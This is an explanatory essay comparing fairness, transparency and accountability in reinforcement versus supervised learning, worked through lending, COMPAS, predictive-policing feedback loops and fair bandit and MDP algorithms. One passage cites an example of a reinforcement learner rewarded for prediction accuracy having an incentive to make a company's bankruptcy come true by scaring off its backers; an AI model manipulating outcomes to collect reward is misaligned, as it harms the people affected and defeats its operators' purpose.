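# Fairness, accountability and transparency in reinforcement learning, compared with supervised learning

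## Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and the three aims

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. In supervised learning, the data are past cases labelled with the right answers, and the program learns to predict the right answers for new cases. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a number (the reward) for the result instead of being shown the right answer, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time.

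Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use learned rules to help decide about people. Since about 2016, many researchers have pursued three aims for these rules: fairness (they treat people fairly), transparency (outsiders can find out how they work) and accountability (someone answers for what they do). Most of the fairness work assumes supervised learning. Lending is a convenient case for comparing supervised learning with reinforcement learning, because it fits both and researchers in both fields already use it.

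### A lender with a fixed dataset

Suppose, for example, that a lender has records of 200 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B, which might be two ethnic groups. Each record holds features, such as income, debts and payment history, and a label for whether the person repaid. The lender uses these records to train a predictor, a function that turns an applicant's features into a score, with higher scores meaning a better chance of repayment. Training picks the function with the smallest loss, a number that grows with each wrong prediction. The lender then chooses a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces defaults but also turns away more people who would have repaid.

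For the moment, assume that the lender knows the label of every applicant, including those it would turn down. The counts are fictional.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 40 | 70 |
| Would default | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, would repay | 32 | 56 |
| Approved, would default | 8 | 4 |
| Approved in total | 40 | 60 |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

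P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

The rates here are 40% and 60%, so the lender fails. Equal opportunity, a criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, applies only to the people who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

This quantity is the true positive rate. It is 80% in both groups (32/40 in group A and 56/70 in group B), so the lender satisfies equal opportunity. The lender also satisfies equalized odds, which adds that approval rates must match among people who would default. Those rates are about 13% in both groups (8/60 and 4/30). *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equalized odds implies equal opportunity, but not the reverse.

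The lender could instead use a separate threshold for each group, lower for A and higher for B, so that it approves 50 people in each. Demographic parity would then hold. But if 4 of the 10 newly approved people in group A would repay, and 7 of the 10 newly refused people in group B would have repaid, the true positive rates become 36/40 (90%) for A and 49/70 (70%) for B, and equal opportunity fails by 20 points. Separate thresholds may also run into legal trouble, but some fairness criteria can hardly be met without them, according to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018).

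Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy the criterion, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without any ill will when the lender has little data on one group. Second, the criterion rules out a perfect predictor. With the counts above, approving exactly the people who would repay means approving 40% of one group and 70% of the other. Equal opportunity always permits the perfect predictor, but it takes the labels as given, along with whatever history led to the two groups' different repayment rates.

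Both criteria are forms of group fairness, which requires some statistic to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Anyone who knows each applicant's group, decision and outcome can check both criteria just by counting, without seeing the model.

### The same lender over several years

The dataset is a snapshot, and loans change the people in it. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. The expected change for a borrower with score x is

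Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

where ρ(x) is the probability of repayment at that score, c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the (negative) change after a default. The formula is still in use: *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that alter the population they describe, builds its credit example on it. Put the gain at 50 points and the penalty at 100, and leave the scores of refused applicants where they were. Under the lender's first rule, group A has 32 gains and 8 penalties, an average rise of 8 points per applicant. Group B rises by 24. The rule satisfied equal opportunity exactly, and group A, which started behind, is now another 16 points behind.

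The lender also sees less than the table shows, because it learns whether a person repays only if it makes the loan. This problem is called selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same problem in bail and hiring. A court that denies bail cannot observe whether the defendant would have returned for trial, and an employer never sees the work of a candidate it rejected.

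Reinforcement learning can represent both facts. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. For the lender, the state is what it knows about an applicant, and the actions are to approve or refuse. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, such as the chance that an approved applicant with a score of 600 returns next year with 650. The reward is a number for each step, here 1 for a repaid loan, −4 for a default and 0 for a refusal. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include any history that matters, such as an old default. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) model lending in nearly this way, and hide the repayment label whenever the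 lender refuses.

A policy is the rule, usually learned, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A threshold on a credit score is a very simple policy. One recorded run of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The learner tries to maximise the expected return, which is the total reward over time with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The Q-value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the policy followed afterwards is optimal.

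A small calculation shows what these quantities do. Take an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying, and let the lender have two years left to run. Approving now has an expected reward of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, so a lender that considers one loan at a time refuses. But repayment raises the applicant's score. Suppose that the chance of repaying a second loan is then 90%, for an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. After a default the lender refuses the second loan and gets 0. This gives

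Q*(s, approve) = −0.25 + γ × 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.25 + 0.375γ

while Q*(s, refuse) is 0. With γ = 0.9, approving is worth 0.0875 and the applicant gets the loan. With γ = 0.5 it is worth −0.0625 and the applicant does not. The two lenders have the same data and the same applicant, and differ in one setting.

A real lender does not know these probabilities and has to estimate them from experience. This requires exploration, which means taking an action that may not look best now in order to learn about its effects. A common method is to choose the action that looks best most of the time and a random one occasionally. Suppose the lender believes that people in group A with scores under 600 repay half the time, when the true figure is 85%. If it always acts on that belief, it refuses them all and never sees the repayments that would correct its estimate. A lender that is too optimistic about a group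 tends to correct its mistake, because it soon sees the defaults. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) shows more generally that learning a predictor only from the labels revealed by past decisions is worse than it could be for both fairness and utility. A policy should therefore sometimes approve applicants from every part of the range.

A bandit is a simpler problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options and its choices do not change later situations. Lending is a bandit problem if today's loans do not change tomorrow's applicants. The lender still has to explore, since it sees only the outcome of the option it chose, but the model cannot represent credit scores that change with each loan. Because bandits leave out such effects, fairness methods designed for them are hard to extend to MDPs, according to *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato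 and Blodgett, 2023).

### Fairness, transparency, accountability and audits

Fairness means that a system distributes its benefits, burdens and errors among people according to some standard of equal or justified treatment. People disagree about the standard. Group fairness compares statistics across groups, while individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar individuals.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines transparency as the availability of information about a system, including its design, its data, how it reaches decisions and where it is used. The paper distinguishes this from explainability, which concerns whether humans can understand the system's processes. For example, a lender could publish every number inside its model and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused the loan.

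In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) writes that an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. The forum might be a regulator, a manager or the voters. For a loan system, the forum questions a responsible party such as the lender. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Transparency alone is therefore not enough, a distinction that *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, also draws. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) describes transparency as passive, since it lets others look for themselves, whereas accountability obliges someone to explain and justify.

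An audit is a structured test of whether a system meets a stated requirement, and the auditor must be able to report a failure. For example, an audit of the lender's fairness might test whether true positive rates in the two groups differ by at most five percentage points. The auditor needs the lender's records, so the audit depends on transparency. Publishing the result also adds to transparency by giving outsiders new information. If the audit documents a failure, a regulator has grounds to question the lender and fine it.

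How independent the auditor must be is less settled. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) accepts a team inside the company if it is operationally separate from the engineers. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI systems fit together, requires an external auditor, an established standard and a test of the whole system. Most of the audits it covers do not meet these requirements. Fewer than 5% of the studies refer to an established standard, and the review concludes that the work is closer to evaluation than to formal auditing. Birhane and colleagues also collected 341 academic audit studies, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some of these audits led to the accountability they were meant to bring.

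### Where the two settings part

In the supervised version of the example, the 200 records stay the same whatever the predictor does. In the reinforcement learning version, the policy determines who gets a loan, the loans change credit scores, and those scores become part of the next round of data. A fairness test on last year's applicants therefore describes a population that the policy has since changed. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a lender that retrains an ordinary credit model on each year's loans creates the same feedback loop, even though the model's mathematics doesn't include it.

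The outcomes of untaken actions are never observed, which can make a fairness test useless. Under the lender's second rule, the true positive rates were 90% and 70%. The lender knows of 36 people in group A and 49 in group B who repaid. It approved all of them, since only approved applicants can repay. The true positive rate measured on those records is therefore 100% in both groups, and the 20-point gap doesn't appear. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the equal-opportunity gap among accepted applicants is zero under every policy. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem because it needs no labels.

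Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with estimates, a practice known as reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this practice and says that most fair classification methods have no way of handling missing outcomes. The estimates introduce their own errors. Under the lender's first rule, where equal opportunity held exactly, 8 of the 60 refused applicants in group A would have repaid. If the lender's model estimates 4 instead and gets group B right, the measured rates are 32/36 and 56/70, or 89% and 80%, and an auditor would report a nine-point gap in favour of group A that does not exist. The distortion depends on both the model's errors and each group's refusal rate, so the same average error distorts the measured rate more in the group that the lender refuses more often.

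A reinforcement learner may also make its training mistakes on real people, whereas a supervised learner makes them on stored records. When a reinforcement learner explores by issuing real loans, an experimental loan that ends in default lowers the borrower's credit score by 100 points. The lender can avoid this by training the policy in a simulator or on logs of past decisions. However, the simulator must accurately model how borrowers respond, and the logs contain no outcomes for loans that were never made.

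Finally, reinforcement learning replaces the correct label, which gives the right answer for a case, with a reward, which only grades what the policy did. A reward of 1 for a repaid loan does not show whether a larger loan or a longer term would have been better. Equal opportunity is defined for people whose correct label is "would repay". An MDP need not contain such a label, so anyone applying the criterion to a policy may first have to find a substitute. Someone also has to choose the reward. The lender's rewards of 1, −4 and 0 leave out the borrower's credit score, which counts only to the extent that it affects later profits. On average, a loan to an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would raise the applicant's score by 5 points but cost the lender half a unit.

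## Why fairness research concentrated on supervised learning

Most work on fairness-aware learning uses the supervised setting, according to *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022). Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that most attention had gone to one-shot classification, where a model sorts each case once and the analysis stops there. They called the understanding of fairness in reinforcement learning "nascent". They date research on the topic to a 2017 paper by Jabbari and colleagues and report growing interest since.

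The gap had narrowed by 2026 but not closed. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "recent burst of interest" in fair reinforcement learning, and new proposals such as *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) keep appearing. But the 2026 paper still calls the work on systems that learn as they decide "relatively limited" compared with the supervised literature. It counts bandits as reinforcement learning, so the gap would look wider under a narrower definition.

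These are specialists' judgements, and most of the specialists work on the neglected side. But Lee and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey of fairness in machine learning generally, according to which much of the literature is about binary classification. The nearest thing to a count is in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), for which Fabris, Messina and colleagues recorded the datasets used in 558 fairness articles published between 2014 and June 2021. The three most popular datasets were all tables of people with a yes-or-no label to predict. We can't work out reinforcement learning's share from this count, because reinforcement learning studies often run in simulators, and Fabris, Messina and colleagues excluded simulations with no link to a real process unless more than one article used them.

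### Labels and error tables

Many fairness metrics compare errors between groups, and an error presupposes a right answer. In supervised classification, researchers put the counts in a confusion matrix, a table of decisions against true outcomes. For group A in the lending example, it looks like this:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 32 | 8 |
| Refused | 8 | 52 |

Calculating equal opportunity requires the first column of the table, while demographic parity requires only the row totals. A lender that learns who repays only by making loans knows how many applicants it rejected, which is the total of the bottom row, but not how many of them would have repaid.

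Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues argue in *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning* that a reinforcement learner normally starts without right answers and collects its data as it acts. Since the reward doesn't supply these answers, they add a separate feedback signal to the MDP that indicates whether an action was correct, when that is known. The signal may be partial, rare or late. In hiring, it comes only after the new employee has worked for a while. In fraud detection, staff check flagged transactions, which identifies true and false positives, but only random checks or customer complaints reveal missed frauds.

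Missing labels cannot be the whole explanation, though. Demographic parity needs no labels, so researchers could have applied it to reinforcement learning policies from the start. Lenders, courts and employers that use supervised models also lack the same outcomes, yet researchers still studied lending, bail and hiring.

The difficulty of testing may have mattered more. According to Nashed and colleagues, anyone with a predictive model and suitable data can measure the model's fairness on a computer. Analysing a policy means examining the action it prescribes in every state, and many of its faults appear only when it acts in the real world. Full evaluation therefore requires deployment, which is expensive, slow and often unsafe. Their example is a power company whose policy sets prices and cuts off neighbourhoods when demand exceeds supply. The company has no data listing the right neighbourhood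 to cut off. Whether the cuts affect one ethnic group more often depends partly on how each neighbourhood responds to the prices, which the company can only estimate beforehand.

### Shared datasets and the COMPAS study

Supervised fairness research also had data that anyone could download. Its best-known dataset came from an audit that the American news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. The audit examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The reporters took scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida, matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and marked who had been booked into jail for a new offence within two years. They reported that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white ones.

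That finding is a difference in false positive rates, so it fitted the supervised framework exactly. ProPublica also released the data. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a review of the field, describes it as a table of 6,167 people, with features such as previous felonies, charge, age, race and gender, and a label for whether each person was re-arrested. Researchers could therefore quickly test a new fairness method on data from a real public controversy.

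COMPAS appeared in 81 of the articles that Fabris and colleagues examined. Adult, a table of 1994 US census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, appeared in 118. German Credit, which holds loans from a German bank in the 1970s, appeared in 35. Fabris and colleagues think these datasets became standard because influential early papers used them, which gave other researchers an incentive to do the same. The data came from real human processes and recorded protected attributes. Using them also signalled that researchers had not made up data to suit their algorithms, which is harder to show when they build a simulator for a reinforcement learning study.

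This habit predates COMPAS, which strengthened it. Adult has been in a public repository since 1996, and Fabris and colleagues trace the datasets' standing partly to papers from 2008 and 2009. Researchers also kept using data with serious faults. German Credit uses the same code for single men as for women who were married, separated or divorced, so nobody can reliably recover an applicant's sex. Many papers still used it to compare men and women, some of them years after a corrected description had appeared.

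Two of the three tables record the results of earlier decisions, although all three look static. German Credit contains only people to whom the bank had granted a loan. The COMPAS data do not clearly show which defendants were held before trial, and their label records re-arrest, which depends on where the police were looking as well as on who committed crimes. Researchers who treated these labels as fixed facts were studying one step of a longer process.

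### The law and the systems in use

Nashed and colleagues connect the choice of problems in fairness research to anti-discrimination law, which has historically dealt with access to things such as housing, jobs and the vote. Fairness papers likewise tend to study systems that may withhold something from a person, such as a job, a university place or release from jail. The models in these papers usually represent only the person the decision is about, and rarely include others it affects, such as the children of someone seeking parole.

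The law is also easier to apply to a fixed rule than to one that changes through experimentation. Lee and colleagues explain that US anti-discrimination and fair-lending law has traditionally focused on a model's inputs. Checking the inputs is less informative when a learner randomises some of its choices, because two applicants with identical inputs can get different decisions. Researchers have compared supervised fairness metrics with European non-discrimination law, but few have done the same for reinforcement learning.

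This evidence shows a connection between the law and the research, but not that one caused the other. The law explains fairly well why researchers chose loans and bail, but less well why they modelled each loan as a single prediction, even though a bank that refuses someone this year may see the same person next year.

A simpler explanation is that there were few relevant reinforcement learning systems to study. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2021) surveyed possible uses of bandits, reinforcement learning and related methods in law and public policy, and found them well established in online advertising but under-explored in government. Part of the difficulty is that a method that works for choosing advertisements may fail in a public agency, which often has several goals at once, learns the results of its decisions late and in batches, and must be able to justify what it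 does.

The reported uses of reinforcement learning also help explain why fairness research concentrated on supervised learning. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reinforcement learning, helped to send Facebook notifications, cool Google's data centres and execute trades at J.P. Morgan. It adds that most AI at the time supported identifiable decisions by people such as doctors and lawyers. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), from CHAI, an AI safety research centre, mentions controlling a nuclear reactor, compressing YouTube videos and planning the movements of Tesla cars. None of these systems decides who gets a loan, bail or a benefit. In 2023, Nashed and colleagues knew of "fair" predictive systems operating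 in many public settings, but of no working system from the research on ethical sequential decisions.

The closest example comes from hiring. Gajane and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues that used 88,666 past job applications to a Fortune 500 company. A bandit algorithm that sometimes chose less familiar kinds of applicants more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic people selected for interview. It also improved the quality of those selected, as measured by their chance of being hired. Supervised algorithms improved quality too, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Because the study used stored records, it showed only what such a system might do in practice.

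Research on fairness over time has tended to follow the technology's actual uses. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most evaluations concern either a specific context such as hiring, or recommender systems, where reinforcement learning is a favoured method. This supports the deployment explanation, although sequential public decisions were already common and only their use of reinforcement learning was rare. Henderson and colleagues point out that many public bodies make decisions sequentially without describing them that way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has to divide its inspections between sites it already suspects and sites it knows little about, and each inspection informs the next round.

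### Two research communities

Researchers who might have connected fairness with reinforcement learning mostly worked apart, in what Nashed and colleagues describe as two largely independent communities. One grew out of machine learning, meets at the FAccT conference (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), and studies predictive systems. The other grew out of classical AI and studies "ethical decision making", mostly in systems that plan sequences of actions.

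Researchers on fairness and on ethical decision making disagree about what good behaviour is. Fairness researchers usually compare failure rates across groups, so a system can make many mistakes and still pass if the mistakes are evenly spread. Researchers on ethical decision making usually write down rules, often from a moral theory such as Kantianism or utilitarianism, and require the system to follow them in every situation. Some of their first prototypes were for military machines that might use lethal force, where the laws of war already supplied rules and group approval rates had no obvious use.

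Fairness researchers also typically start with data and ask what a model has learned from it, whereas planning researchers start by writing down the states, actions and rewards, which together form a hypothesis about how the world works. If the power company's state leaves out whether anyone in a neighbourhood depends on medical equipment, planning cannot take it into account. Nashed and colleagues found that the reasons for such choices often go unpublished, which leaves outsiders little to examine.

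Researchers who did consider the social effects of reinforcement learning mostly asked about control and safety. Whittlestone and colleagues first discuss human oversight. A doctor can review each recommendation from a diagnostic tool, but nobody can review hundreds of small adjustments to a building's energy use as they happen, and a system that continues to learn may change faster than its overseers can follow. They then discuss safety, since mistakes during training can harm real people. Better simulators would reduce that risk, but they would also let a company train a system in private and release it with little public warning.

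The same paper discusses rewards that favour whoever designs or profits from the system, attacks and deliberate misuse, and the automation of manual work. It considers group differences mainly in connection with data. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, which gives companies and governments a reason to collect more, and data gathered to manage a city's traffic or energy could later be used to police groups that already face discrimination. The paper recommends tracking the technology's progress, adapting existing standards to it, and working out what responsible development and reward design would mean. In 2021 these were mostly anticipated problems, because deep reinforcement learning was not yet widely used.

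### A retrained model is already sequential

Arguably, the contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning is partly artificial. "Supervised" describes how a model learns from a dataset, not where the dataset came from. A lender that retrains its credit model on its own loans already has a feedback loop.

Predictive policing shows how much this can matter. Police in Los Angeles and other US cities used a program called PredPol to decide where to send patrols. It estimated future crime in each area from past incidents, and added each day's new incidents to its data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed a simplified version with one officer and two areas, A and B.

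Their model is an urn of coloured balls, each standing for a recorded incident. Every day, someone draws a ball at random, and its colour determines which area the officer visits. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with a new ball of the same colour if the officer discovers a crime. At first, the model includes only crimes that the officer discovers, so an area without a patrol adds nothing to the records. It assumes that the officer discovers crime at its true rate, with no prejudice or error.

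Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. The records should then end up split evenly between them, but they generally don't. The long-run share depends on the starting balls and on chance in the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split between 0% and 100% is equally likely. An officer who picked an area by tossing a fair coin each day would eventually learn that the crime rates are equal.

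Now let a visit to A find a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%. If x is the share of patrols that go to B, then B's expected share of the new records is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

With patrols split evenly, B's share of new records is 52.4%, exactly its share of the crime (11/21). But patrols follow the records. Once B gets 52.4% of patrols, 54.8% of the new records come from B, which sends still more patrols there. The formula gives a number larger than x for any x between 0 and 1, so B's share keeps rising past the correct value. Ensign and colleagues prove that every patrol eventually goes to B, even though the crime rates differ by only one percentage point.

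Residents also report crimes, and in the model they do so regardless of where the officer is, which weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues measured this effect using data from Oakland, California, where earlier researchers had estimated drug use from public health surveys. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of patrols. Its simulated share went to 100% when the data included only officers' discoveries. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 60% if discoveries and residents' reports are weighted equally.

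They also found a correction that doesn't require changing the prediction program. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the correction discards 90% of the incidents officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Each area then contributes records as if officers had visited both equally often, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In 300 simulated years of PredPol, the uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed around the right rates but were still noisy.

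The proof shows that the loop can arise without a biased officer or a faulty algorithm. The Oakland figures come from simulations, so they don't establish how large the effect was in any real city. The correction depends on discovered and reported incidents matching the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, in which case their correction might not work.

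PredPol did not use reinforcement learning, but its situation can be described in those terms, with the records as the state, the patrols as actions and the new incidents as transitions. Performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict, describes the same situation in supervised terms. It uses a function D(θ) that gives the distribution of the data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Gohar and colleagues note that this formulation leaves out every other reason the data might change.

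The neglect therefore extends beyond reinforcement learning. Gohar and colleagues find that most fairness methods assume a constant environment, an assumption that fails for a retrained credit model as well as for a reinforcement learner. Reinforcement learning still differs from supervised learning because a reinforcement learner chooses its actions partly for their later effects. Whittlestone and colleagues repeat an example of a system that predicts a company's bankruptcy and makes the prediction come true by scaring away the company's backers. An ordinary predictor may do this by accident, but a reinforcement learner rewarded for accuracy would have an incentive to do it.

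### Which causes still hold

The separation between the fairness and reinforcement learning communities has weakened most. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues presented work on reinforcement learning and fairness at FAccT, the conference that Nashed and colleagues had associated with predictive systems three years earlier. The shortage of deployed systems has also eased, since developers now use reinforcement learning to train chatbots, an application that Reuel and Ma listed in 2024 as a gap in fairness research.

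The law is still an obstacle for loans and insurance. Lee and colleagues describe the legal status of reinforcement learning in credit assessment and insurance pricing as unclear, which probably discourages companies from deploying it. Without deployments, there are few cases that could clarify the law.

Missing labels still make fairness harder to measure, though they no longer hinder theory much, because researchers have defined fairness for MDPs in terms of returns instead of errors. Lee and colleagues find few established practices for evaluating fairness in sequential systems when the outcomes of untaken actions are missing.

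The lack of shared data has changed least. In 2024, Gohar and colleagues still listed benchmarks for comparing long-term fairness methods as future work. Two years later, Lee and colleagues compared five lending methods on synthetic applicants over ten simulated quarters, but said they meant the simulations to illustrate mechanisms rather than to benchmark algorithms for deployment.

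## Never favouring a worse option while learning

The first formal rule for fair reinforcement learning concerns a learner that does not yet know which of its options is best. Suppose a lender can make one loan a day and sees one applicant from each of several groups. It wants to choose the applicant most likely to repay, but at first it knows little about who repays in any group. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed that the lender must never give an applicant a higher chance of the loan than someone more likely to repay, even while it is still learning. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the rule from bandits to MDPs and found that a learner that obeys it can take impractically long to learn.

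### The rule for bandits

In Joseph and colleagues' model, each option stands for a population, such as an ethnic group, and each round presents one person from each. Write fᵢ for the expected reward from choosing today's person from population i, which for the lender might be the chance of repayment. Write πᵢ for the probability that the learner chooses that person. A learner is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this condition holds in every round and for every pair of people:

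πᵢ > πⱼ only if fᵢ > fⱼ

The allowance δ is needed because an unlucky run of defaults can make any learner confident of something false. The rule does not require equal numbers of loans for each group, so group A may get fewer if its members repay less often on average. But when an applicant from A is at least as creditworthy as that day's applicant from B, the lender cannot favour the one from B.

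A lender that already knew everyone's chance of repaying could follow the rule without worsening its results, by choosing the best applicant and breaking ties at random. The rule worsens results only because the lender has to learn. Until it has good evidence that one option is better than another, it must choose both equally often.

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, handles the simple case where everyone in a group counts as identical. For each group it keeps a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true average reward. Suppose a lender's intervals for repayment are 70–90% for group A, 55–75% for B and 40–60% for C. The lender can tell that A is better than C. But the intervals for A and B overlap, so either group might be better and they need equal chances. The same is true of B and C, so all three groups get a third of the loans each. If more data narrow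 B's interval to 57–73% and C's to 42–54%, C's interval no longer overlaps B's, and the algorithm drops C permanently.

Overlapping intervals can keep many options linked for a long time. Joseph and colleagues prove that, on some problems with k options, every fair algorithm must choose at random for a number of rounds proportional to k³, whereas ordinary algorithms start to do well after a number proportional to k. In these problems, neighbouring options differ by at most about 1/k, so telling them apart takes about k² observations of each. Random choice spreads the observations over all k options, which brings the total to about k³ rounds. With ten options, this means 1,000 rounds instead of 10, ignoring constant factors. All their results also hold for a weaker rule that requires equal chances only for people who are exactly equally good.

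When applicants differ in their features, the number of rounds a fair learner needs depends on how those features determine repayment. If the relationship is linear, the number grows only polynomially with the number of features. But if people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past default, a fair learner may need exponentially many rounds. Because a fair learner can't act on a guess, fair bandit learning resembles "knows what it knows" learning, in which a program must either predict accurately or output "I don't know". Joseph and colleagues explain the difficulty by showing that the two problems are about equally hard.

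Under easier conditions, following the rule can sacrifice little reward. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, assume a fixed set of options, linear rewards and cases that arrive at random. They measure regret, the reward lost compared with knowing the best option from the start. Over T rounds, the unavoidable regret grows like log T without the fairness rule and like (log T)² with it. At a million rounds, the rule multiplies unavoidable regret by about 14, ignoring constants.

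### Replacing immediate reward with Q*

In an MDP, immediate reward is a poor measure of an option's quality. The patient lender described earlier expected to lose money on a first loan but to profit once it counted a second. A rule based on immediate reward would forbid the lender from favouring approval. Jabbari and colleagues therefore compare actions by Q*, which includes later rewards. In their example, a firm can hire from familiar backgrounds, which is productive at first, or hire more broadly, which costs more now but may give it a stronger pool of applicants later.

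Let L(s, a, h) be the probability that the learner takes action a in state s after history h. The learner is fair if, for every pair of actions a and a′,

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′) ⇒ L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h)

This must hold in every round and every state, with probability at least 1 − δ over histories. It must also hold in any MDP the learner might face, which is the most demanding requirement.

Jabbari and colleagues also define two relaxations, each with a tolerance α. Approximate-choice fairness lets the learner favour a worse action slightly:

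Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′) ⇒ L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h) − α

Approximate-action fairness lets it favour a slightly worse action as much as it likes:

Q*(s, a) > Q*(s, a′) + α ⇒ L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h)

With α = 0.1 and two equally good actions, a learner under approximate-choice fairness can split its choices no more unevenly than 55% to 45%. Under approximate-action fairness, it can always choose the same action, even if that action's Q* is 0.08 lower than the other's.

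### A chain of twenty states

The lower bound comes from a simple MDP with states numbered from 1 to n. The learner starts in state 1. In every state it can go right, to the next state, or left, back to state 1. Going right in the last state keeps it there. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 per step except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1, and the learner cannot find out which until it gets there.

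If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, every route yields the same reward, so left and right have equal Q* in every state. The fairness condition then applies in both directions, and the learner must choose each with probability ½. If the last state gives a reward of 1, right is always better, and a fair learner could choose it every time. But the two versions look identical until the learner reaches the end. Since it has to be fair in both, it must choose left or right with equal probability at every step until then, except with probability δ.

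Reaching state n from state 1 takes n − 1 moves to the right in a row. Let E(m) be the average number of steps needed for m in a row. The learner first needs m − 1 in a row, which takes E(m − 1) steps on average, and then makes one more move. Half the time that move is to the left and it has to start again. So

E(m) = E(m − 1) + 1 + ½E(m)

which rearranges to E(m) = 2E(m − 1) + 2. Since E(0) = 0, the next values are 2, 6 and 14, and in general E(m) = 2^(m+1) − 2. With 20 states the learner needs 19 moves in a row, which takes 2²⁰ − 2 = 1,048,574 steps on average. Without the fairness constraint, it could go right 19 times and be there. Each extra state adds one step for the unconstrained learner and roughly doubles the time for the fair one.

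Early success is also rare, so the average is not misleading. A successful run could start at no more than T points in T steps, and each start succeeds with probability 1/2^(n−1). A fair learner's chance of reaching the end of the 20-state chain within 1,000 steps is therefore below 0.2%. Until it gets there, it earns 0.5 per step, although 1 per step is available.

Jabbari and colleagues turn this into a theorem about near-optimal performance. They also generalise it to k actions, only one of which moves forward, so the time grows like kⁿ. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms need only polynomially many steps in n.

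Approximate-choice fairness reduces the number of steps needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of states. With α = 0.1, the learner can go right 55% of the time, which cuts the average for 20 states to about 190,000 steps.

Approximate-action fairness helps more on long chains, because discounting leaves a distant reward with little effect on Q*. In a chain of 100 states with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 in the last state and α = 0.1, the Q* values of left and right differ by more than α only in the last 38 states. Elsewhere the learner may favour either action. Learning time can then depend on how far ahead the learner looks instead of on the number of states.

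### How Fair-E³ works

Jabbari and colleagues built an algorithm, Fair-E³, that satisfies approximate-action fairness. They adapted it from E³, a 2002 algorithm by Kearns and Singh. Faster algorithms existed, but they tend to be optimistic, preferring actions with uncertain effects in case these turn out well. This is an efficient way to learn, but a fair learner can't favour an action just because its effects are uncertain.

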